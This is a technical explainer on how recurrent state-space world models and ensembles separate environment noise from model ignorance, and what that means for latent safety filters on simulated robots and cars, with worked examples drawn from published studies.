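# Telling environment noise from model ignorance in stochastic latent world models

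## How a world model with random latents feeds a safety filter

A latent world model is a neural network that compresses a robot's observations, usually camera images, into a state and predicts how that state changes when the robot acts. The robot can use the model to simulate an action before taking it. Many of these models are stochastic, meaning that for a given state and action they output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single one. That distribution may be wide because the world is random, because the camera misses something that determines the outcome, or because the training data never covered the situation.

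A safety filter is software between a robot's controller and its motors that replaces actions it predicts will end in an accident. Some recent filters use a latent world model and treat high uncertainty as a danger in itself. The cause of the uncertainty matters because a robot can often work safely around randomness that is well represented in its training data, but where data are missing, the prediction and any safety judgement based on it may be worthless.

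### One step of the model

The usual stochastic latent model is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as part of PlaNet, an agent that plans from camera images, and the later Dreamer agents kept it. Newer designs exist, but *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a dominant architecture for learning control from images.

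An RSSM's state s consists of a deterministic memory h and a random latent z. The action is a and the observation is o. One time step runs as follows.

1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the last state and the last action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. A second network takes hₜ alone and outputs the prior, p(zₜ | hₜ). This is the model's distribution over the latent before the new image comes in.
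3. The image oₜ arrives. An encoder combines it with hₜ and outputs the posterior, q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), and the model draws zₜ from that.
4. A decoder reconstructs the image from hₜ and zₜ.

The prior depends on the last action through hₜ, so its spread represents the remaining uncertainty about the next latent given the past and that action.

An RSSM has both a deterministic and a random part because a purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model has to pass everything it remembers through repeated random draws, and in practice it loses information. Memory matters under partial observability, when observations do not reveal everything that determines what happens next. In one of PlaNet's test tasks, for example, a cart rolls out of the fixed camera's view, and the model has to keep track of it. An RSSM's encoder takes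 in h as well as the current image, so the same image can lead to different latents after different histories. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) contrasts this with an earlier world model that encoded each image on its own.

Hafner and colleagues added the restriction that all information from an image must pass through the random draw of z. Without it, the network could send the image to the decoder along the deterministic path, and z might carry very little information.

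### Training the prior and the posterior

Training uses recorded sequences of images and actions. It maximises the following quantity, summed over time steps, where the expectation E runs over latents from the posterior:

E[ ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) ] − KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The sum is a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the recorded images. Its first term rewards good reconstruction, which trains the encoder to put information about the image into z. With PlaNet's Gaussian decoder, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared pixel error.

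The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from posterior to prior, which is the average of ln q − ln p over draws from the posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the posterior puts its weight where the prior had put little. One can read it as the information that the image added to what h already implied. Subtracting it pulls the prior towards the posterior, which is how the model learns to predict. It also pulls the posterior towards the prior, which limits how much detail z takes from the image.

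These two effects can interfere with each other, since training can shrink the divergence either by predicting better or by discarding detail. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the DreamerV2 paper, therefore gave the pull on the prior a weight of 0.8 and the pull on the posterior a weight of 0.2. The change improved results on 44 of 55 Atari games. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses weights of 1 and 0.1 and switches both pulls off once the divergence falls below one nat (about 1.44 bits).

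The encoder can still lose important details. DreamerV2 did badly at the game Video Pinball, and "Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models" suggests that the reconstruction term may be the cause. The ball fills a single pixel, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction loss. A robot's camera image may contain hazards of about that size.

PlaNet and the first Dreamer used a Gaussian z, with a mean and a variance for each dimension. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use a categorical z, which in DreamerV2 consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. If a car may swerve left or right, a single Gaussian has to cover both outcomes and the empty middle between them, whereas a categorical variable can put half its probability on each outcome. DreamerV2 scored higher with categorical latents than with Gaussian ones on 42 of the 55 games and lower on 8. Hafner and colleagues suggest this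 ability to represent separate outcomes as one of several possible explanations, but say they do not know the reason.

The argument also holds only for one variable at a time. Once h is fixed, the prior draws the 32 variables independently, so if "left" and "right" differ in several of them, a sample can combine part of one outcome with part of the other. DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical, so the uncertainty read off its prior never reaches zero, even in a perfectly predictable world.

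For planning and controller training, the model runs without images. It starts from a posterior state computed from a real observation, takes an action, updates h, draws z from the prior, and repeats. This process, called imagination, takes little compute. DreamerV2 trained its controller on 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million real inputs. But no observation corrects the sequence after its first state. Berger and colleagues found that imagined sequences tend to slide back towards well-recorded regions of the latent space, even when the real system would have gone elsewhere.

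### The safety filter

Classical safety filters need equations of motion and a hand-written definition of failure. Both are hard to write down for a robot that must not spill the contents of an open bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) took both from a world model instead. Their latent safety filter has a failure margin, a safety value and a fallback policy.

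The failure margin ℓ(s) is a small classifier on the latent state. People (or a simulator) label recorded images as failures or not, and training makes ℓ negative for the failures and positive for the rest. The margin covers only failures that are already visible. The safety value V(s) looks ahead:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ E[ V(s′) ] }

Here s′ is the next state that the world model imagines after action a. The value is the smaller of the current margin and the highest expected next value over all actions. Because of the minimum, reaching a safe state later cannot offset an earlier failure. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a failed 28-step sequence, the margin flagged only the last image, in which the blocks lay flat, while the value turned negative at step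 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The fallback policy picks the action with the highest predicted value. The filter uses the world model to predict the state one step after the controller's proposed action. If that state's value exceeds a small threshold, the robot executes the proposed action; otherwise, it executes the fallback action. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with an RSSM trained on 2,000 random trajectories. From 250 starting states in which a collision was still avoidable, the fallback policy kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for a policy with access to the car's true position. In the block task, filtering cut the failure rate from 36% to 20% over 50 trials.

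Those results depend on the recordings, because the filter's safety guarantee holds only in the world as the model represents it. Gaps in the data can distort that representation and make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues left all right turns out of the training data, the filter became too cautious and marked states as unrecoverable if a right turn was the only escape. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the opposite error. The training data contained no trajectory that entered a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot outside the region. A filter that relies on such a prediction will let the car enter.

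Their remedy is a second kind of failure. Each transition gets an uncertainty score u, and the filter counts the transition as a hazard when u exceeds a threshold ε, which they set from held-out recordings. The combined margin is

min{ ℓ(s), κ(ε − u) }

with κ a positive scaling constant. It goes negative either when the classifier detects a failure or when the model is too uncertain. Since this margin replaces ℓ in the equation for V, the filter steers away from uncertain regions in advance, just as it steers away from obstacles. The score belongs to the state and action together. Scoring the predicted state alone would miss the jumping car, because the spot where it lands looks entirely ordinary.

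### Noise and model ignorance

Whether that rule makes sense depends on what u measures. Noise (aleatoric uncertainty) is the spread in outcomes that remains however much data of the same kind anyone collects. Model ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is the uncertainty that more data would remove. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has no ignorance about the next toss but still cannot predict it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, states more generally that if the exact distribution of outcomes is known, no epistemic uncertainty is left, even when several outcomes remain possible.

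The words "of the same kind" matter in the first definition because a new sensor can make noise predictable, as *JUCAL* also notes. Whatever a camera misses is therefore noise only relative to that camera. The boundary between noise and ignorance also depends on the model. If a network is too small to represent the true distribution, no amount of data removes the resulting error. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, observes that some definitions classify this error as noise and others as ignorance.

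The second definition also has a problem, because the extra data have to come from the right place. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training data come from one location, while the outcome at a second location depends on a hidden coin flip that has no influence on the first. Even a million more samples from the first location do not reduce the uncertainty about the second, but one sample from the second removes it. Young concludes that such uncertainty needs its own category. For a safety filter it is still ignorance, and an especially worrying kind, because a robot that only records its usual routes will never reduce it.

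### A car in two places

The simulated car in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates the difference. It drives at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer, by up to 1.25 radians per second. The world model receives pictures of the car on its map. At each 0.05-second step, the simulator may flip the sign of the steering command, so that left becomes right, and the flip is not visible in the picture. The training data consist of 4,000 trajectories with random actions and random flips.

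A single step at full steering turns the car about 3.6 degrees left or right. Without flips, holding the wheel hard left for a second would turn it about 72 degrees. If the steering is as likely to be flipped as not at each step, the average turn is zero, but the car typically ends up about 16 degrees to one side or the other of its original heading, and more recordings would not narrow that spread.

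Suppose a car of this sort drives on a map with two unusual places. In the flip zone, the steering command flips at random, and the training data contain thousands of passages through it. In the unrecorded corner, the steering works perfectly, but no training trajectory went there. A well-trained model has a lot of noise and almost no ignorance in the flip zone. In the corner there is no noise, but the model's ignorance is large, and a few recorded drives there would remove most of that ignorance.

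*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two errors a filter can make, accepting a hazard and refusing safe actions. In the flip zone, the likely error is refusal. If u rises with any kind of spread, the filter blocks the whole zone, including a wide empty stretch where neither outcome of a flip could hurt the car. Close to an obstacle, a flip may cause a crash, and the filter should then step in because one of the well-documented outcomes is a collision, not merely because the prediction is wide. The filter should account for that collision through ℓ and V.

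In the unrecorded corner, the filter is likely to err by accepting an action it should reject. The corner may be harmless, but the filter has no grounds for assuming so, and the model's prediction there can be both narrow and wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a similar case in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a model on 1,500 car trajectories, then added a slippery zone, absent from the data, in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. An uncertainty score like the one Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy use stayed low across the whole map, and the filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle.

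Changing the threshold ε does not fix a score that mixes noise with ignorance. If the flip zone scores at least as high as the corner, no ε lets the car through the zone while keeping it out of the corner.

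## What the spread of an RSSM's prediction measures

Papers on world models commonly treat the random latent of an RSSM as a measurement of the environment's noise. *ELVIS* (2026), a paper on planning from camera images, describes its latent z as "capturing aleatoric uncertainty". According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the random part captures environmental uncertainty and offers "principled uncertainty quantification". If that were right, a safety filter could get the noise directly from the prior and would need a separate method only for the model's ignorance.

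The width of an RSSM's prior partly reflects randomness in the environment. In the flip zone, where the steering command may reverse at any step, training widens the prior because the same memory and action lead to different images. But the prior can also be wide for reasons unrelated to randomness in the environment, and the width alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### What the prior has to match

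The KL term trains the prior to match the posterior, so the prior's spread depends on what the encoder outputs. Take one dimension of a Gaussian latent, a fixed memory h, and all the images that could come next. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ_q and a variance σ_q². The prior has to cover all of these cases with a single mean μ_p and a single variance σ_p². The variance that minimises the average divergence is

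σ_p² = average of σ_q² + variance of μ_q + (average of μ_q − μ_p)²

The first term comes from the encoder's random sampling. If the encoder outputs a standard deviation of 0.3 for a perfectly predictable image, the best prior also has a standard deviation of 0.3. Training encourages the encoder to keep some width, since a posterior much narrower than the prior increases the divergence. The encoder narrows a dimension only as far as better reconstruction makes up for that increase.

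The second term is the variation in the encoder's mean from one possible image to another. It includes noise and everything relevant that h does not contain. At the start of a recording h is empty, so the prior has to cover every scene in which a recording might begin, even if the world is fully deterministic. Wheel slip that the images do not show also widens the prior. If the slip lasts for the whole drive, h can account for it after a few images of the car turning too little, and the prior narrows again. If the slip comes and goes at random at every step, as the steering flips do, memory does not help and the spread remains.

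*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, similarly describes z in the Dreamer agents as acting like a "random effect" that helps generate each image, so that h need not store all the necessary information. On this account, z serves partly to hold image content, and its prior is wide wherever h leaves much of that content undetermined.

The third term is the squared error of the prior's mean, and it grows when the network underfits. If the car always turns the same way at some spot but the network has not learned the turn, the easiest correction is a larger variance. More training or a larger network would remove this part of the spread, even though it looks exactly like noise in the output.

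The prior can also be too narrow. An encoder that leaves a small moving object out of z also leaves out that object's randomness. A network that has memorised a few recordings can predict a narrow spread around each recorded outcome, even where repeating the situation would have given a different one. A Gaussian latent also has no fixed unit. If the encoder doubles the scale of a dimension and the rest of the model adapts, every standard deviation in that dimension doubles while the divergence stays the same, so a spread of 0.3 in one model cannot be compared with 0.3 in another.

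### Free bits and uniform mixing

Two techniques in DreamerV3's training also affect the spread. The first is free bits, a one-nat cut-off for the KL term. Hafner and colleagues use it to avoid a degenerate solution in which the latents are trivial to predict because they contain too little information about the image. PlaNet and the first Dreamer used a similar rule with a three-nat threshold.

Below the one-nat threshold, nothing trains the prior to be more accurate. Suppose a model encodes the steering flip in a single latent variable and predicts everything else perfectly. The divergence is then about −ln p nats, where p is the probability the prior gave to the outcome that occurred. This stays below one nat as long as p is above 0.37. For a fair flip, the prior can settle anywhere between 37:63 and 63:37 without correction. If the steering never flipped, training could stop correcting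 the prior once it gave the true outcome a probability of 37%, which would look like a lot of noise. The threshold has less effect in complicated scenes, where the divergence stays above one nat anyway.

The second device is the 1% uniform mixture, which DreamerV3 applies to both the encoder and the prior. Hafner and colleagues had occasionally seen spikes in the KL loss. These can occur when the posterior is certain of a class to which the prior gives almost no probability, because the divergence then has no upper limit. The mixture prevents this by giving each of a variable's 32 classes a probability of at least 0.01/32, or about 0.0003, so one variable can contribute at most about 8 nats to the divergence.

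The cost is a minimum entropy. Consider a deterministic world and a network that puts all its own probability on the right class. After mixing, that class has probability 0.99 + 0.01/32 = 0.9903, and each of the 31 others has 0.0003125. The entropy of one variable is

−0.9903 ln 0.9903 − 31 × 0.0003125 × ln 0.0003125 = 0.0096 + 0.0782 ≈ 0.088 nats

and for 32 variables it is 32 × 0.088 ≈ 2.8 nats. That is as much entropy as four fair coin flips, in a world without any randomness. The maximum, with all 32 variables uniform, is 32 × ln 32 ≈ 111 nats, so the floor is low by comparison. Its effect on sampling is larger than the comparison suggests, because in about 27% of draws at least one of the 32 variables lands on a class to which the network itself gave no probability.

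The entropy left after subtracting the 2.8 nats would still not measure the world's randomness, because it depends on how many variables the encoder happened to learn to use for a random event. The prior treats its 32 variables as independent once h is fixed, so their entropies add up. A steering flip therefore adds about 0.7 nats if the encoder represents it in one variable, but about 7 nats if the encoder changes ten variables whenever the steering flips.

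### Surprises blamed on the transition

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified a further source of spread in the way RSSMs infer their latents. They distinguish two kinds of belief about a past state. The filtered belief uses only the images up to that moment, which are all a robot has while it is acting. The smoothed belief uses the whole recording, including later images, which are available during training and can change what one should believe about the earlier state.

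An RSSM's encoder computes its belief about the latent z at time t from the past and the image at t, and does not revise that belief using later images. To compute the KL term, training samples the previous latent from this filtered belief and compares the prior and the posterior for the next one. If the new image shows that the sampled previous latent was probably wrong, training still uses it at full weight. The prior then has to assign a reasonable probability to a jump from the wrong latent to the right one, although no such jump took place, and it does so by increasing its variance.

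Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a person who holds a box and says it contains a hamster. The listener believes it, and then a cat jumps out. The listener should conclude that the person lied, but a learner that cannot revise its earlier belief has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

Suppose an object drifts along a line in random steps with variance 0.01, and a sensor measures its position with an error variance of 0.025. Even an ideal filter's estimate of the current position has a variance of about 0.012, so its prediction of the next position has a variance of about 0.022. Less than half of that is noise in the motion. The rest comes from uncertainty about the current position, but a model that treats that position as known can attribute it only to the transition.

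Becker and Neumann tested the effect on a system with known noise. It had a four-dimensional state that followed a slightly damped oscillation, with a transition variance of 0.01 and an observation variance of 0.025. They generated 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and learned the transition matrix and a single transition variance, which started at 1. They fixed everything else at its true value and averaged the results over ten seeds. The outcome depended on the training objective:

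- Under the RSSM's objective, the learned variance was much larger than 0.01.
- Under an objective with smoothed beliefs, the learned variance matched the true value, and the learned transition matrix was about ten times closer to the true one.

The smoothed version gave the same result with exact formulas as with a neural network for inference, so the overestimate came from the objective and not from the network's imperfections.

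*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) supports the general diagnosis. It proves that an encoder without access to future observations generally learns neither the correct filtered belief nor the correct smoothed one, even with unlimited network capacity, and it lists PlaNet among the affected models. Such an encoder must use one distribution for all possible futures. The best one under the KL objective is proportional to a geometric mean of the smoothed beliefs, whereas the correct filtered belief is their ordinary average. Suppose the future will show the state to be near −1 or near +1 with equal probability, with a variance of 0.1 in either case. The correct belief now has two peaks and a variance of 1.1, but the geometric mean has a variance of 0.1 and a single peak at 0, where the state almost certainly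 is not. An RSSM's posterior can therefore be too narrow while its transition is too wide.

Bayer and colleagues also found that the problem disappears when the dynamics are deterministic or when an observation already determines the latent state. The second condition may well hold for the car. If each picture clearly shows the car's position and heading, a later picture adds nothing to what is known about an earlier moment, so the flip zone's spread should contain little of this inflation. The inflation would matter more if something hid the car for part of the drive.

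The four-dimensional test also doesn't show how large the inflation is in a full RSSM. Becker and Neumann left out the deterministic memory h, and they fixed the observation model so that the latent had to represent the physical state. A full RSSM learns its own latents, so it could store "the person said hamster" instead of "there is a hamster", and then the cat would not contradict anything in memory. For full RSSMs, they compared the agents' rewards but did not compare the learned variances.

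### Whether the extra noise helps

RSSM agents perform well even though they may misjudge noise and do not estimate their model's ignorance. Many other agents that learn a model of their environment do estimate it, because a controller in training keeps reaching states that the model has not seen. Becker and Neumann propose that the overestimated noise makes up for the missing estimate, because a model that has to give unlikely events a higher probability is less prone to overconfident predictions from limited data.

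To test this, they changed an RSSM so that it could use future images during training. An extra recurrent network ran backwards through each recording and passed a summary of the later images to the encoder. If the inflated noise had been helping the agents, their returns should fall without it. The mean final return did fall on all six tasks with a PlaNet agent and on all eight with a Dreamer agent. On a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, the PlaNet agent's return fell from 783 to 233 out of a possible 1,000.

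However, the agents may have done worse because the encoder's input had changed rather than because the noise had shrunk. No later images are available while the robot acts, so the backward network received only the current image and an empty memory, which in training happened only at the last step of each 50-step sequence. Becker and Neumann suspect that the backward network was a poor addition to the architecture. They also tried to restore the missing caution with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that repeated predictions differ. The variation among those predictions can serve as an estimate of ignorance. Dropout did not help this model on average.

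The better evidence comes from the model proposed to replace the RSSM, which uses smoothed beliefs without a backward network. With a Dreamer agent, adding dropout to this model raised the return on a pole swing-up task from 442 to 819, compared with 837 for the RSSM. On a reaching task, it raised the return from 291 to 646, compared with 562 for the RSSM. These results fit the idea that a model trained on smoothed beliefs needs some other protection against overconfidence. They do not show that inflated noise is what protects the RSSM, since nobody varied that noise on its own.

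Extra noise in an RSSM's predictions may keep a controller from exploiting small errors in the model, but a safety filter can't rely on that noise to measure the model's ignorance. Training raises the variance where the recordings contained surprises. The unrecorded corner contributed none, so nothing specifically raises the variance there.

### Kalman smoothing in the latent space

The replacement is called the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). It is based on the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a state with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. For each image, the encoder outputs a summary w and a variance R that indicates how far to trust it. If the current prediction has mean m and variance P, the new mean is

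m + P / (P + R) × (w − m)

R is smaller for clearer images, so a clear image moves the estimate most of the way to w and one that shows little hardly moves it. The model skips the update if no image arrives, and makes one update per sensor if several send readings at once.

At each step of the VRKN, a neural network uses the current estimate and the action to produce the linear dynamics and the transition noise. After a forward pass through a recording, a fixed set of equations runs backwards and computes the smoothed beliefs for training. Because these equations have no weights of their own, a good smoothed belief requires a good filtered one, which the robot uses when it acts. The VRKN has no separate deterministic memory, which purely stochastic versions of the RSSM had seemed to need.

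Becker and Neumann compared Dreamer agents built on the two models. For the harder tests, they modified four standard simulated control tasks. In some tests, discs or walls moved across the image, and in others an image arrived only every four to eight steps. A third group combined these infrequent images with readings of the robot's joints or position at every step. Several tests also added random noise to the actions. The table gives the average of the mean final returns over the tasks in each group.

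| Test | Tasks | VRKN | RSSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 8 | 715 | 695 |
| Discs over the image, noisy actions | 4 | 557 | 510 |
| Walls over the image, noisy actions | 4 | 752 | 685 |
| Missing images | 4 | 543 | 397 |
| Missing images, noisy actions | 4 | 497 | 295 |
| Rare images plus robot's own sensors | 4 | 738 | 637 |

The VRKN's advantage over the RSSM is largest where images are missing, as expected. Over several steps without an image, the model's estimate slowly drifts away from the true state. When the next image arrives, an RSSM has to attribute the whole correction to the last transition, while smoothing spreads it over all the steps since the previous image. The VRKN did about equally well whether it skipped the update for a missing image or, like the RSSM, received a placeholder and a flag marking the image as missing, so its advantage did not depend on skipping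 the update.

In a follow-up study, *KalMamba*, Becker, Freymuth and Neumann (2024) kept the Kalman smoothing but used Mamba, a fast network for long sequences, for the dynamics, so that the model could process all steps of a recording in parallel. Their comparison is cleaner because they trained the same type of controller on top of KalMamba, the VRKN and the RSSM, which leaves the world model as the main difference. On four tasks with noise in both the observations and the actions, KalMamba and the VRKN clearly beat the RSSM. On the standard image tasks, KalMamba did slightly worse than the RSSM. They used four seeds per task and describe the study as small in scale.

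Both studies measured returns, so they show that agents act better under noise and missing information with Kalman smoothing, but not that the VRKN's noise estimates are correct on these tasks. The VRKN also restricts its transition noise output to values between 0.001 and 0.1, so a designer's choice limits its spread too. Its dropout could in principle indicate ignorance, but Becker and Neumann switched it off when they evaluated the agents, so they did not test whether it would flag an unfamiliar state.

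### Outside the training data

A noise estimate is calibrated if it matches the errors that occur. Where a model predicts a variance of 0.04, the squared error of its mean should average 0.04. In their work on safety filters, Seo and colleagues report that the variance or distribution an RSSM predicts is not calibrated to the noise in the dynamics. They say this is because training optimises the random latents for sampling useful next states, not for modelling noise explicitly. They make this point to justify a design choice and do not analyse it in detail, so it is more a practical observation than a measured result. It agrees with what the training objective implies, and it concerns the kind of model that latent safety filters use.

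Calibration is possible where there are recordings, but in the unrecorded corner the prior is extrapolating, because the training objective is a sum over recorded steps and none of them lies there. Two RSSMs could therefore reach the same training loss even if one predicts a narrow distribution in the corner and the other a wide one. The width depends on the architecture, the starting weights and how closely the corner resembles recorded places. If the corner looks like an ordinary stretch of road, the prior is likely to be as narrow as it is on ordinary roads, but if it looks like the flip zone, the prior may be wide even though steering works perfectly in the corner. The uniform mixture doesn't correct this, because it adds the same 1% everywhere.

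A better noise model would not solve this problem. Ignorance concerns how much the prediction could change if the model had seen other data or fitted the same data differently. A single RSSM has one set of weights and outputs one distribution for each state and action, so it doesn't show how much the prediction would change. If a perfectly calibrated prior for the flip zone is identical to an extrapolated prior for the corner, no calculation on the prior alone can tell the two places apart.

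Once the next image arrives, the divergence between posterior and prior provides a further signal, since a confident but wrong prediction produces a large value. But the filter has to judge an action before that image exists. Each steering flip also produces a divergence, however well the model has learned the flip zone. This divergence averages at least about 0.7 nats if z records the flip's outcome. The encoder also extrapolates when it processes an image unlike any in its training data.

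Imagining further ahead does not expose the gap either, because Berger and colleagues found that long imagined sequences tend to drift back to familiar states. To estimate ignorance, they train an ensemble of additional predictors alongside the RSSM, as do Seo and colleagues.

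## Splitting predictive uncertainty into noise and ignorance

An ensemble gives several predictions for the same state and action, while a single RSSM gives only one. If all members predict the same wide distribution, the spread looks like noise. If each member predicts a narrow distribution but in a different place, the spread of their average looks like ignorance. Two standard formulas quantify this. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the names "noise" and "ignorance" fit the results only under assumptions that trained ensembles often violate.

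### Entropy and variance

Let y be the outcome and θ the weights of the model. In Bayesian statistics, the training data lead to a probability distribution over θ that favours weights which explain the data well. Statisticians call this a posterior too, although it concerns the weights and not the latent z. Each θ gives a prediction p(y | θ). Averaging these predictions over θ gives p(y), whose entropy H splits into two parts:

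H[ p(y) ] = E_θ H[ p(y | θ) ] + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is the uncertainty one would expect to remain if someone revealed the right weights, so it counts as noise. The last term is the mutual information between outcome and weights, which measures how much the outcome would reveal about the weights. It counts as ignorance. For an ensemble, the averages run over the members, and the mutual information becomes the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the mean prediction. It is zero only if all members predict the same distribution. (The Jensen–Rényi divergence applies the same subtraction to a different entropy.)

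The law of total variance gives a similar split:

Var(y) = E_θ[ Var(y | θ) ] + Var_θ( E[y | θ] )

Here the noise is the average variance of the members' predictions, and the ignorance is the variance of their means.

Rescaling affects the two formulas differently, which matters because Gaussian latents have no fixed unit. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) note in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how one measures it and can be negative, whereas the mutual information does not change. If an encoder doubles the scale of one latent dimension, the total and the noise in the entropy formula both rise by 0.69 nats and the ignorance stays the same. In the variance formula, all three terms quadruple.

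### Three pairs of predictions

Suppose the car turns either left or right at some spot, and two ensemble members each predict the probability of a left turn. Their average prediction is 0.5 in all three cases below.

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Noise | Ignorance | Total variance | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
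| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

For the predictions 0.99 and 0.01, their average, 0.5, has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Each member's entropy is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats. The difference, 0.637 nats, is the mutual information.

Two members that have both learned the flip zone would each predict 0.5. In the unrecorded corner, one might confidently predict left and the other right. A filter that uses only the averaged prediction cannot distinguish these cases, because the total uncertainty is the same in both. If the members predict 0.7 and 0.3, they disagree considerably about the odds, yet the entropy formula attributes 88% of the total to noise.

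If both members predict 0.99, the ignorance term is zero whether or not they are right. Alamri and colleagues measure how unrealistic a model's predictions are as the sum of the noise, the ignorance and a bias term, which is the divergence from the mean prediction to the true distribution. If the car turns left only half the time, two predictions of 0.99 have a bias of 0.637 nats, which can't be computed from the ensemble alone.

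### Models with random latents

*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg et al., 2017) applies both formulas to networks that, like an RSSM, use a random latent. The network computes y = f(x, z; W) + ε, where x is the input, W the weights, z a latent and ε a small additional noise term. The model draws a new z for each data point but uses the same W throughout, so randomness from z counts as noise and uncertainty about W counts as ignorance.

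The calculation has to draw a set of weights first, hold it fixed while drawing many values of z, and compute the entropy or mean of the resulting outcomes. It then repeats this for other sets of weights and compares the results. With only one draw of z per set, the outcomes would differ even if all the sets were identical, and the calculation would count noise as ignorance. With N draws per set, the variance of the means still includes 1/N of the noise variance. In their control experiment, Depeweg and colleagues used 50 sets of weights with 25 draws each, so about 4% of the noise variance ended up in the ignorance estimate.

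The split was correct on small problems. One test had 750 training points in three clusters, with noise that varied along the x-axis. The ignorance estimate was high in the gaps between clusters, and the noise estimate was separate from it.

The control experiment used a simulated industrial plant. The 30,000 recorded transitions came from a controller that kept the plant's settings in a medium range, so the data left out large parts of the state space. Depeweg and colleagues then trained new controllers inside the model. They penalized some for any variation in cost, and others only for variation in expected cost between sets of weights. Penalizing ignorance alone gave a better trade-off between low cost and a small gap between predicted and real cost. A longer version, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), also lets an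 expert set how strongly the controller should avoid noise. A safety filter needs the same adjustable setting to keep the car out of the corner while still letting it through the wide part of the flip zone.

### Whether an ensemble represents a posterior

The entropy formula averages over a posterior, but a typical ensemble is five or ten networks trained from different starting weights. Young shows that such an ensemble can differ greatly from the posterior. In a noisy version of the hidden-coin problem, the outcome at the second location matches the coin with probability 0.9. The prediction there should have 0.325 nats of noise and 0.368 nats of ignorance. In an ensemble that matched the posterior, half the members would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1.

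Young trained eight networks across many random versions of the problem. The training data contain no information about the coin, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.5, and every network approaches it. The ensemble estimates ignorance from disagreement between the networks, so its estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

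The ensemble in a latent safety filter usually trains on one fixed set of recordings, so nothing forces its members to agree in the corner. For this situation, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than data points. Training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the data, and each member keeps its random starting weights in all other directions. The ensemble's variance at an input x is

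α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the data. If the true weights come from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ² ‖Px‖². Doubling α therefore quadruples the estimated ignorance without any change in the data.

Young concludes that disagreement depends on the training procedure, not on the model's ignorance. The formula allows a milder conclusion for a filter, because the estimated and correct variances are both proportional to ‖Px‖². In this linear case, the ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly and only the scale is arbitrary, which a well-chosen threshold can compensate for. The ranking is less reliable in a deep network, which learns its own features and may treat an unfamiliar input as familiar.

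The ignorance term also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of ensemble members, or of the number of possible outcomes if that is smaller, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. With five members, the limit is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, while the entropy of a whole DreamerV2 latent can reach 111 nats. If each of the five members predicts a distribution with an entropy of 20 nats, ignorance makes up at most about 7% of the total, even if the distributions do not overlap at all.

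A related limit appears when all members are very confident of the same outcome. Suppose one of two members is certain of a left turn and the other gives a right turn a 1% probability. The formula yields 0.028 nats of noise and 0.0035 of ignorance, so it attributes most of this small disagreement to noise. Christensen and colleagues show that the noise always exceeds the ignorance once a finite ensemble's total uncertainty is low enough. They prove the exact boundary for two outcomes and support it with simulations for more than two.

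They also trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, leaving three image classes out of the training data. As the networks grew, ignorance fell to about 20% of total uncertainty, but the networks got better at detecting the missing classes, so a low share does not by itself make the ignorance estimate useless. However, the noise estimate often detected those classes better than the ignorance estimate did, which should not happen if each measures what its name suggests. Adding ensemble members raised the share of ignorance and improved detection.

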